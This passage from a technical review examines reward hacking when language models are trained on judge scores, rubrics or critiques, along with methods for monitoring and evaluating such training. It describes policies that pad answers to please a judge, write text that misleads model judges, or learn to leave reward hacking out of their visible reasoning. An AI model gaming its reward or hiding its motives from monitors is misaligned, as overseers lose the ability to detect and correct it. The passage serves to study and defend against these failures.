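|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 53% | 39% | 7% | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 12% | 67% | 20% | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.2% | 55% | 45% | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0% | 14% | 86% | 9.9 | 4.7 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary summaries with excellent ones, and the true average and the judge's average both rise. Later it replaces excellent summaries with padded ones. The judge's average keeps rising, but the true average ends up below where it started. If the judge also scored some ordinary summaries a point too low, the last two rows would hardly change, because the policy has almost stopped writing ordinary summaries by then.

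An audit of the untrained policy's outputs could easily miss this error, since only 1 in 100 is padded. Zhang and colleagues note that excellent examples are just as scarce. Developers can get some from stronger models or by rewriting responses, but a reward model trained on these may learn to recognise the source's features instead of quality. The team therefore uses the examples to write rubrics, comparing varied, excellent responses to find criteria that distinguish them. They report that these rubrics substantially reduced over-optimisation.

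### Rubric Dropout

Even a good rubric gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much reward hacking this causes. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check 16 rollouts per prompt against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not involved in training, to score the policy's answers to questions from other datasets.

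With the 8-billion-parameter model on medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak near step 200.

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve without making one curve fall as the other rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy's writing changes. But the policy's answers also became more uniform and template-like, which supports their explanation.

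Their remedy works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the program randomly drops about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three.
2. It scores all 16 rollouts on the criteria that remain. If each rollout had its own selection, comparing their scores would be meaningless.
3. It makes a new selection at every training step and uses the full rubric for testing.

Suppose one of six criteria for a story is "uses vivid imagery", and the policy has learned to satisfy it with a string of metaphors. If half of the criteria are dropped at random in each step, the metaphors earn no reward in about half of the steps. A story that is better in most respects will usually still beat the others in its group, whichever criteria remain.

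Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, dropout doesn't change the direction of the update on average. It does add noise, and it adds the most noise to rollouts whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established explanation.

Dropout is less effective when several criteria are nearly the same. If the rubric also asks for "sensory detail" and "rich description", the metaphors may satisfy all three criteria. Dropping each criterion independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so it would remove all three 50% of the time. This improved the stronger judge's scores further at the same dropout rate.

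The table shows the stronger judge's scores. The peak is the highest score in a 600-step run without dropout, and the other figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Peak without dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
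| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in nearly every case but never prevented it. With the largest model in science, stopping near step 200 without dropout would have given a score of about 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping in time therefore helps more than dropout, but it requires a second judge, which cost at least 20 times as much per token here. Dropout is still useful to developers who check rarely or notice the decline late.

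Scale Labs presented the method in September 2026 as a one-line fix at virtually no additional cost. The cost claim holds when the judge checks the whole rubric in one call, as Scale Labs' judge did. Nobody has shown that the method works for stories, where the criteria most likely to be exploited, such as vivid imagery, may also matter most.

### Stronger judges and panels of judges

A judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit than one that scores immediately, but policies trained on a reasoning judge's scores can learn a more general kind of deception. Some of these policies scored well with a stronger judge kept out of training as a check, partly because they had learned to write texts that mislead language models. The same texts also scored well on ArenaHard. Both judges' scores could therefore rise without any improvement that a reader would notice.

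Several judges can also share the same fault. When Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with an equally strict majority vote of five, one policy still refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the other refused to name 95%. At least two of three other judges also rejected 76% to 88% of the correct answers that one judge rejected.

A missing criterion causes a different kind of failure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the training judge, which accepts criteria that stronger judges reject, from gaps in the rubric. When the rubric has gaps, even a strong judge that follows it prefers responses that judges without the rubric consider worse overall. For example, a library summary written as a list, "Closure in March. Fewer visits. Roof: £400,000", might meet every criterion and still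 read badly. A stronger judge with the same rubric wouldn't catch this, so the second judge should also compare texts without the rubric.

### Whether critiques reduce hacking

Ye and colleagues claim that Experiential Learning reduces reward hacking because the policy never trains on a score. After training, they tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of the training prompts. Experiential Learning had improved the model less than GRPO on these prompts, but more on the held-out requests, AlpacaEval and WildBench. They suggest that the GRPO-trained model had partly learned patterns that raise the reward on the training prompts without improving other answers.

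This is weak evidence about hacking. A policy that had overfit its training prompts would show the same difference. A habit such as writing longer answers also carries over to new prompts, so it would raise the held-out scores too if the evaluator shared the training judge's preference for longer answers. Having two judges score the same answers throughout training, as Yang and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. The runs were also short, at about 88 steps, while the divergence in Yang and colleagues' runs appeared only after 200 or more. However, steps in the two studies may not be comparable.

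Ye and colleagues say that advice addresses the hacking that comes from compressing an assessment into a number, but that a biased or badly calibrated feedback model remains a separate source of hacking. If a judge detects that one of two summaries is wordy but gives both a 7, its critique can still mention the wordiness. But if the judge treats padding as thoroughness, the critique passes on that mistake, and may do so more efficiently than a score. A score can reward a sentence about the history of libraries only after the policy has written one, whereas advice to "add historical context" can prompt the policy to write it.

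One advantage of distillation over a score is that it limits how far the policy goes. Suppose 20% of the untrained policy's summaries are padded, and bad advice raises this to 60% in the teacher. The policy will approach 60% and stop there. With a reward that gives padded summaries one extra point, and a penalty of $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy pads 93% of its summaries. But the limit holds only if the teacher stays frozen. If the developers replace the teacher with the trained policy after each pass, and the advice multiplies the odds of padding by the same factor each time, the share rises from 60% to 90% and then to 98%.

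In Luo and colleagues' experiment, praise for concision led to ever shorter answers. This shows that written feedback can cause a policy to over-optimize even without a score.

### Writing worse drafts to earn more for the revision

Training on revisions allows a kind of reward hacking that training on single outputs doesn't. If the reward depends on how much the revision improves on the draft, the policy can get a higher reward by writing a worse draft. For example, it might leave out a story's ending, then add it in response to the critique.

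*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that this happened in its own code. In its method, a model answers a question, reads a challenge to its answer, and gives a final answer. The model is rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer, so the paper checks that the accuracy of first answers doesn't fall. The method passed this check, but accuracy rose even without the reward, so the result doesn't show that the reward is harmless.

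A second check is how often the model copies the challenger's answer. It copied the answer in 69% of cases without a reward for judging the challenge, and in 39% to 42% with one. For a policy that learns from critiques, the equivalent would be to count how often a revision repeats sentences from the critique.

The method by Song and colleagues avoids the most direct form of this problem. It subtracts the first drafts' mean score only when it updates the policy on the revisions, so the update on first drafts doesn't reward a worse draft for the larger improvement that follows. Developers should still track first-draft scores separately.

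### Monitoring a training run

A developer could combine these checks in the following procedure. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Set aside 200 prompts before training, and record the untrained policy's scores and text counts on them.
2. Every 20 steps, have the policy answer these prompts. The training judge and a judge from another model family both score the answers, and the second judge also compares them with the untrained policy's answers without seeing the rubric.
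3. Have a program count length, repetition, copying and refusals, and report the results separately for different kinds of text, such as court reports and sports news.
4. Every 100 steps, ask people to compare 50 pairs of texts from the current policy and an earlier version, without telling them which is which.
5. Stop if the second judge's score falls clearly below its peak in two checks in a row, or if people prefer the earlier version. Keep the version from the peak.

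The separate counts in the third step matter because averages can hide a serious loss in one subject. In Yue and Vance's runs, policies trained by the judges refused about as many questions overall as policies trained with equally strict random rejections. Only the breakdown by subject showed that the judge-trained policies had stopped answering most questions in one subject.

For the fifth step, developers need to know how much scores vary by chance. If the score difference between two versions of the policy on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the average difference over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a fall of 3 points is about twice the standard error. With 50 human comparisons and no real difference, one version or the other would win 33 or more about 3% of the time.

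The extra cost is moderate. With the batches Ye and colleagues used, the training judge reads about 41,000 rollouts in 20 steps. Scoring 200 answers with a second judge that costs 20 times as much per reading would add about 10% to the cost of judging, and the comparisons in the second step would add more.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) checks for invented detail by having a model compare each claim in a text with a Wikipedia article. The model counts a date, number, name or title as unsupported unless the article confirms it. It also counts vague claims as unsupported, so the policy can't pass by avoiding specifics. The same check would work for summaries if the model compared them with the original article instead.

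Some checks can go into the reward. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, found that models often hacked the judge in early experiments. It now screens each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, and an answer that fails gets no reward. Hedging is a problem because a judge might accept an answer that names two possibilities if one of them is right.

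A check that affects the reward gives the policy something new to exploit. If summaries fail at 101 words, the policy may learn to write exactly 100. Developers should therefore keep some of the counts, the second judge and the human comparisons out of training. Choosing the best version of the policy by the second judge's score also slightly favours versions that benefit from that judge's errors, so a final test needs different judges or new readers.

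### Critiques of private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of reward hacking. For example, a policy might write, "The grader likes historical background, so I'll add a sentence about the first public libraries." Developers can learn from such a sentence why the policy pads its answers, which a word count would not show.

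If the judge also critiques the reasoning, training the policy on that critique can teach it to hide reward hacking. Suppose padding earns one extra point, and the judge deducts two points if the reasoning mentions the grader's preferences. The policy then scores highest by padding its answer and leaving those preferences out of its reasoning.

| What the policy does | Change in reward |
|---|---|
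| Doesn't pad | 0 |
| Pads and writes down why | −1 |
| Pads without writing down why | +1 |

The model earns the highest reward when it pads its answer without mentioning the reason. Training may therefore remove the sentence about the grader and leave the padding, and the developers would lose their best evidence of the problem. The update makes the highest-scoring combination more likely, so this can happen without a deliberate plan to deceive anyone.

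Self-distillation carries the same risk. A teacher given the critique "don't mention the grader" will assign a lower probability to sentences that mention the grader, and the policy will learn to leave them out. Computing the loss only on the final answer, as Rezaei and colleagues did for a different reason, would avoid training directly on the reasoning. The judge should also see only the answer, so that its critique can't refer to the reasoning. Some risk would remain because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers may also change how the policy reasons.

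If the reasoning shows hacking, developers can fix the cause. In this example, they would change the judge or rubric so that padding no longer earns a point, and use the reasoning only to check whether the change worked.

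## Measuring whether the writing improved

The final test of a policy needs new prompts, new readers and a judge that was not used to train the policy or to choose which version to keep.

### A test that doesn't repeat the training judge's opinion

A fair comparison between a policy trained on critiques and one trained with GRPO on the same judge's scores could run as follows.

1. The developers set aside prompts before training and search the training data for near copies of them.
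2. Each policy writes one text per prompt, with the same sampling settings and the same target length. Nobody picks the better of several attempts.
3. A program strips out the formatting and shows each pair in random order, without labels.
4. Readers choose the better text or call a tie.
5. An independent judge compares the same pairs in both orders, without the training rubric.

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write very long texts, has a similar design. It compares the model with six leading models on 200 real user requests, judged first by GPT-4.1 and then by people. The choice of prompts may also matter. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) finds that model rankings on writing tests usually agree more closely with people's rankings when the prompts and answers use less common phrases.

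Both policies should get the same computing budget. If the critique method writes eight drafts and eight revisions per prompt, the GRPO policy should get sixteen rollouts. Critiques also take longer to generate than scores, so matching total computing time is better than matching the number of texts.

A target length won't make every pair equal. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, deals with this by adding length and counts of headings, bold text and lists to the regression that turns votes into ratings. With length alone, the version for two policies is

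$$\log \frac{P(\text{new policy wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})} = \alpha + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $\ell$ is a text's length and $\alpha$ measures the preference at equal length. If readers choose the new policy's texts 60% of the time but $\alpha$ is only 0.1, the regression predicts a win rate of 52.5% for texts of equal length. Developers should report both figures, because a longer summary may have won by including the roof repair.

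The independent judge supplements the readers but doesn't replace them. In *QUIET* (2026), a test of story completion, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Pro scored how well texts met creative constraints. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a coarser scoring scale didn't raise it. Averaging repeated judgments from one judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* averages over seven times as many judgments as usual, but still treats its win rates only as indications of quality because the remaining disagreement may reflect real ambiguity.

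### Isolating the effect of the words

Even a clear win over GRPO wouldn't prove that the content of the critiques mattered, since the two policies also learned by different algorithms. A cleaner experiment keeps the algorithm fixed and changes only the text that the policy, or its teacher, reads about each draft. One judge scores and critiques every draft in all four conditions. For the story about Mara's umbrella, the texts might be:

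| Condition | Text about the draft |
|---|---|
| Critique | "Someone has stolen the umbrella, but in the next sentence Mara shakes it dry. Change 'it' to 'her coat'." |
| Score only | "6/10" |
| Rubric only | "A good story is consistent, has tension and gives its characters distinct voices." |
| Shuffled critique | "The keeper's dog disappears after the first page. Bring it back when the lighthouse goes dark." |

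The score has to appear in the prompt, like the other texts. A separate GRPO run can then show whether the whole method is worth using.

Critiques may work better than scores only because they often repeat the rubric, which teaches the policy what a good story needs. The rubric condition tests this by giving the policy the criteria without any comment on the draft. If critiques also work better than the rubric alone, then having the judge read the draft helped.

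The shuffled critique was written about a story for another prompt. It matches a real critique in length, tone and kind of advice, so if it works equally well, the policy didn't need comments on its own text. If real critiques work better, the result is harder to interpret, because advice about a lighthouse can damage a story that doesn't have one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, critiques of other drafts gave worse results than no critique. Comparing the shuffled critiques with the scores would show this damage. Developers could also add a critique of a different draft for the same prompt, which should do less harm.

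Ye and colleagues came closest to this experiment on open-ended requests, but they did not test shuffled critiques, and they trained their score-only policy with a different algorithm, GRPO. Song and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed when they replaced critiques with one-sentence verdicts, but they tested only puzzles and mathematics.

### How many comparisons are enough

If readers prefer the new policy's text with probability $p$, the number of independent comparisons needed to tell $p$ from 50% is about

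$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column assumes 1,000-word stories read at 250 words a minute.

| True win rate | Comparisons | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 650 |
| 55% | 780 | 104 |
| 60% | 190 | 26 |
| 70% | 47 | 6 |

Readers in Meta's study chose the trained model in 35 of 38 judgments, which puts its win rate between 79% and 97% with 95% confidence. If the result had been close to even, the margin would have been about 16 points either way. A test of that size would detect a true win rate of 55% less than one time in ten.

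The formula assumes independent comparisons without ties. If a fifth of the pairs tie, getting 780 decisive answers takes about 980 comparisons. Three readers of the same pair don't provide three independent answers either. With $m$ readers per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between their answers, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With three readers per pair and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1.8, so a test for a 55% win rate needs about 1,400 judgments on 470 pairs. It takes fewer judgments to use 780 prompts with one reader each and give perhaps 100 of the pairs to three readers to measure agreement. The same correction applies when a test uses several texts per prompt. Ye and colleagues' held-out test used four responses to each of 250 requests, and those 1,000 responses provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

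The four-way experiment needs more comparisons because it tests the critique policy against each of the other three, which raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this, but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate to about 1,040 per test, or 3,100 in total.

More readers can't make up for having only one training run. Ye and Benton found that two runs of the same method can produce different policies. If the true win rate has a standard deviation of 4 points across pairs of runs, the average over three pairs has a standard error of at least 2.3 points, however many people read the texts.

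### Expert and casual readers

Professional writers and casual readers may prefer different stories, so developers have to decide whose opinion to measure. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the answer, had screenwriters, poets and other experienced writers make over 5,000 blind comparisons between models. It criticises public voting sites because users often choose within seconds, which favours confident prose and polished formatting. Quick readers can miss faults such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair.

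Developers could recruit both casual readers and experts and report each group's preferences separately. If casual readers prefer the new policy and experts prefer the old one, an average near 50% would hide the disagreement. Casual readers' preferences still matter for a product they will use, but a test should give them time to finish the stories.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses pairs of texts from an earlier expert study. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a common standard, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The study kept only pairs on which at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point. These filters are useful for testing judges, but a final test of a policy should keep the close and disputed pairs, because dropping them would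 make any improvement look clearer than it is. Readers in that final test also shouldn't be taught the training rubric, or they may repeat the training judge's opinion.

### Variety and stock phrases

Each story may be good on its own even if the policy keeps writing the same one. To check, developers can have each policy write ten stories for every prompt and convert them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings. With $m$ stories and embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$, a simple measure of variety is

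$$V = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where the cosine is near 1 for stories with similar meanings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) includes a measure of this kind among its tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) corrects its measures of novelty and diversity for length and compares models with 201 people on the same tasks. A human baseline is useful because nobody knows in advance how different ten stories about Mara ought to be. Incoherent stories can also look varied, so developers should count only those that readers find acceptable.

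Some evidence suggests that training on scores can reduce variety. Yang and colleagues saw answers become more uniform during rubric training, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* measured more repetition in stories after ordinary training. Neither result shows whether training on critiques would preserve more variety.

Ye and colleagues give a theoretical reason why training on critiques might preserve more variety than training on scores. Reinforcement learning concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards, whereas distillation trains the policy to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If a judge slightly prefers happy endings, for instance, a policy that matches a frozen teacher writes them only as often as the teacher does. But the teacher may become less varied after reading the judge's critiques, and a policy that can't match it exactly may drop its rarer endings. Developers need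 to measure the variety of the teacher, the trained policy and the GRPO baseline to find out.

Embeddings can miss a phrase that recurs in otherwise different stories. A program can count phrases of four or more words that appear in stories for many unrelated prompts, and compare the count with that for human stories. NC-Bench's *Bad Writing Habits* checks for clichés, overwrought prose, and words and character names that AI models overuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 both scored 87% on its prompt about entering an ancient ruin. The benchmark also penalises the passive voice and heavy use of the past progressive, which some good stories need, so its score measures the absence of certain habits and is only weak evidence of quality.

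### Checking summaries claim by claim

People can check much of a summary's quality against the article. Before they see any output, they list the facts that a good summary should contain. They then split each summary into claims and mark whether the article supports each one. For the library article, they might list five key facts: the closure, its date, the fall in visits, the roof repair and the rejected request for a delay.

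| Summary | Supported claims | Key facts covered | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council will close the Mill Street library because too few people use it. Many residents are angry about the decision." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 21 |
| "The council will close the Mill Street library in March because visits have fallen and the roof needs £400,000 of repairs." | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 21 |

Readers should consider the three columns together, because a policy can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little or cover every fact by writing too much. They should still compare the summaries as a whole, since a list of correct facts may read badly.

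A model's overall ratings are often too generous to replace this check. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) had a judge rate, from 1 to 10, how free recent models' summaries were of invented facts. On three public collections, every model's average was at least 9.972. In another test with ten languages, every average was between 9.95 and 10. The models may have invented very little, but such scores can't show which invented least.

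Detecting small differences in accuracy also requires large samples. To distinguish a policy with 3% unsupported claims from one with 2%, people would have to check about 3,800 independent claims from each. At four claims per summary, that is 950 summaries per policy. A model could flag likely errors first, provided people also check a random sample of the claims it accepted.

### WritingBench and EQ-Bench Creative Writing

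Many studies of critiques use public benchmarks instead of recruiting new readers. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 requests in six areas, from finance and law to literature. Only 242 are in literature and the arts, so the overall score mostly reflects practical writing. A model writes five criteria for each request, a judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the result is the average of these scores. The original judge was a small model trained for this task. With this judge, the method agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for methods with fixed criteria.

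An April 2025 update to WritingBench reduced it to 1,000 requests, switched the judge to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and multiplied leaderboard scores by ten, according to the project's own description (X-PLUG, *WritingBench*, 2025). Scores from different versions therefore aren't comparable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.35 in Wu and colleagues' original test and 5.71 in Song and colleagues' test, which used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

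Wu and colleagues also give an example of why the judge used in training shouldn't score the final test. They had their judge select the better half of 24,000 training examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on that half. The same judge then gave the model 8.49 and OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview 8.15. The small model had surely improved, but much of its lead probably came from learning what this judge scores highly.

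EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 focuses on stories. According to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogues benchmarks, it has 32 prompts that test skills such as humour, romance and unusual points of view. A model answers each prompt three times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores the 96 texts with a rubric. The judge then compares texts by different models, and a system similar to Elo turns the wins and their margins into a rating. Training studies usually report the rubric score, from 0 to 100, while leaderboards use the rating.

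With only 32 prompts, small gains are uncertain. If the difference between two policies varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. The test setup can also affect scores more than the training does. With GPT-4o as the judge, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 73.8 in Ye and colleagues' study and 63.27 in Huang and colleagues'. That gap is several times larger than the gain from critiques in either study.

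The benchmark tries to limit biases towards length and confusingly poetic prose, but Surge AI reports that the benchmark's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. Surge doesn't say how many comparisons that figure covers. In one of Surge's examples, several experts preferred a plainer story to one with four metaphors in its first five sentences, while the judge preferred the ornate story on nearly every criterion. A model trained towards ornate prose could therefore rise in the benchmark's ranking as its stories got worse.

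Rankings on these tests in 2026 are hard to compare. Evy, which ranks models for writers, lists EQ-Bench ratings as ranging from about 1300 to 2220. It also describes the judges as trained raters, although the judge is a language model. That model may have changed, since selfhypnosis-ai's *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge* describes a set of EQ-Bench preferences from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4. Other tests have different leaders. Surge's experts ranked Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 highest, while *AGC-Bench*, published in July 2026, has Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 among the leaders for creativity overall. These lists don't show which model wrote best in late 2026, because newer models have come out since.

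### What human readers have compared so far

Several studies did have people judge the trained policies, but they compared different things.

| Study | What the policy learned from | What it was up against | Readers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | Summaries revised after human comments | Training on unrevised summaries | 51% against 44%, each compared with Reddit users' summaries |
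| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Summaries revised after human comments | Training on human summaries | 31.3% against 28.9%, each compared with human-written summaries |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Texts revised with a trained critic | Texts revised with an untrained critic | 35 to 7 on 50 tasks |
| Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026 | Verdicts from a judge that writes critiques | Scores from an ordinary reward model | 62.7% of comparisons won |

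The gaps in both studies by Scheurer and colleagues may be due to chance. The result of Kim and colleagues is too lopsided for that, since it would occur less than once in 10,000 times if their two policies were equally good. It supports the claim that better critiques lead to a better policy, but it doesn't show whether critiques work better than scores, because both policies learned from critiques. In the study by Li, Lei and colleagues, as in Meta's, the policy never received a critique.

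Song and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used model judges to get their writing results for methods that put critiques into the reinforcement learning loop or distil them. In Song and colleagues' results, the judge preferred stories from self-distillation to stories from GRPO. If human readers partly shared that preference and chose the self-distillation stories 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons, or 26 hours of reading, would probably be enough to detect it.
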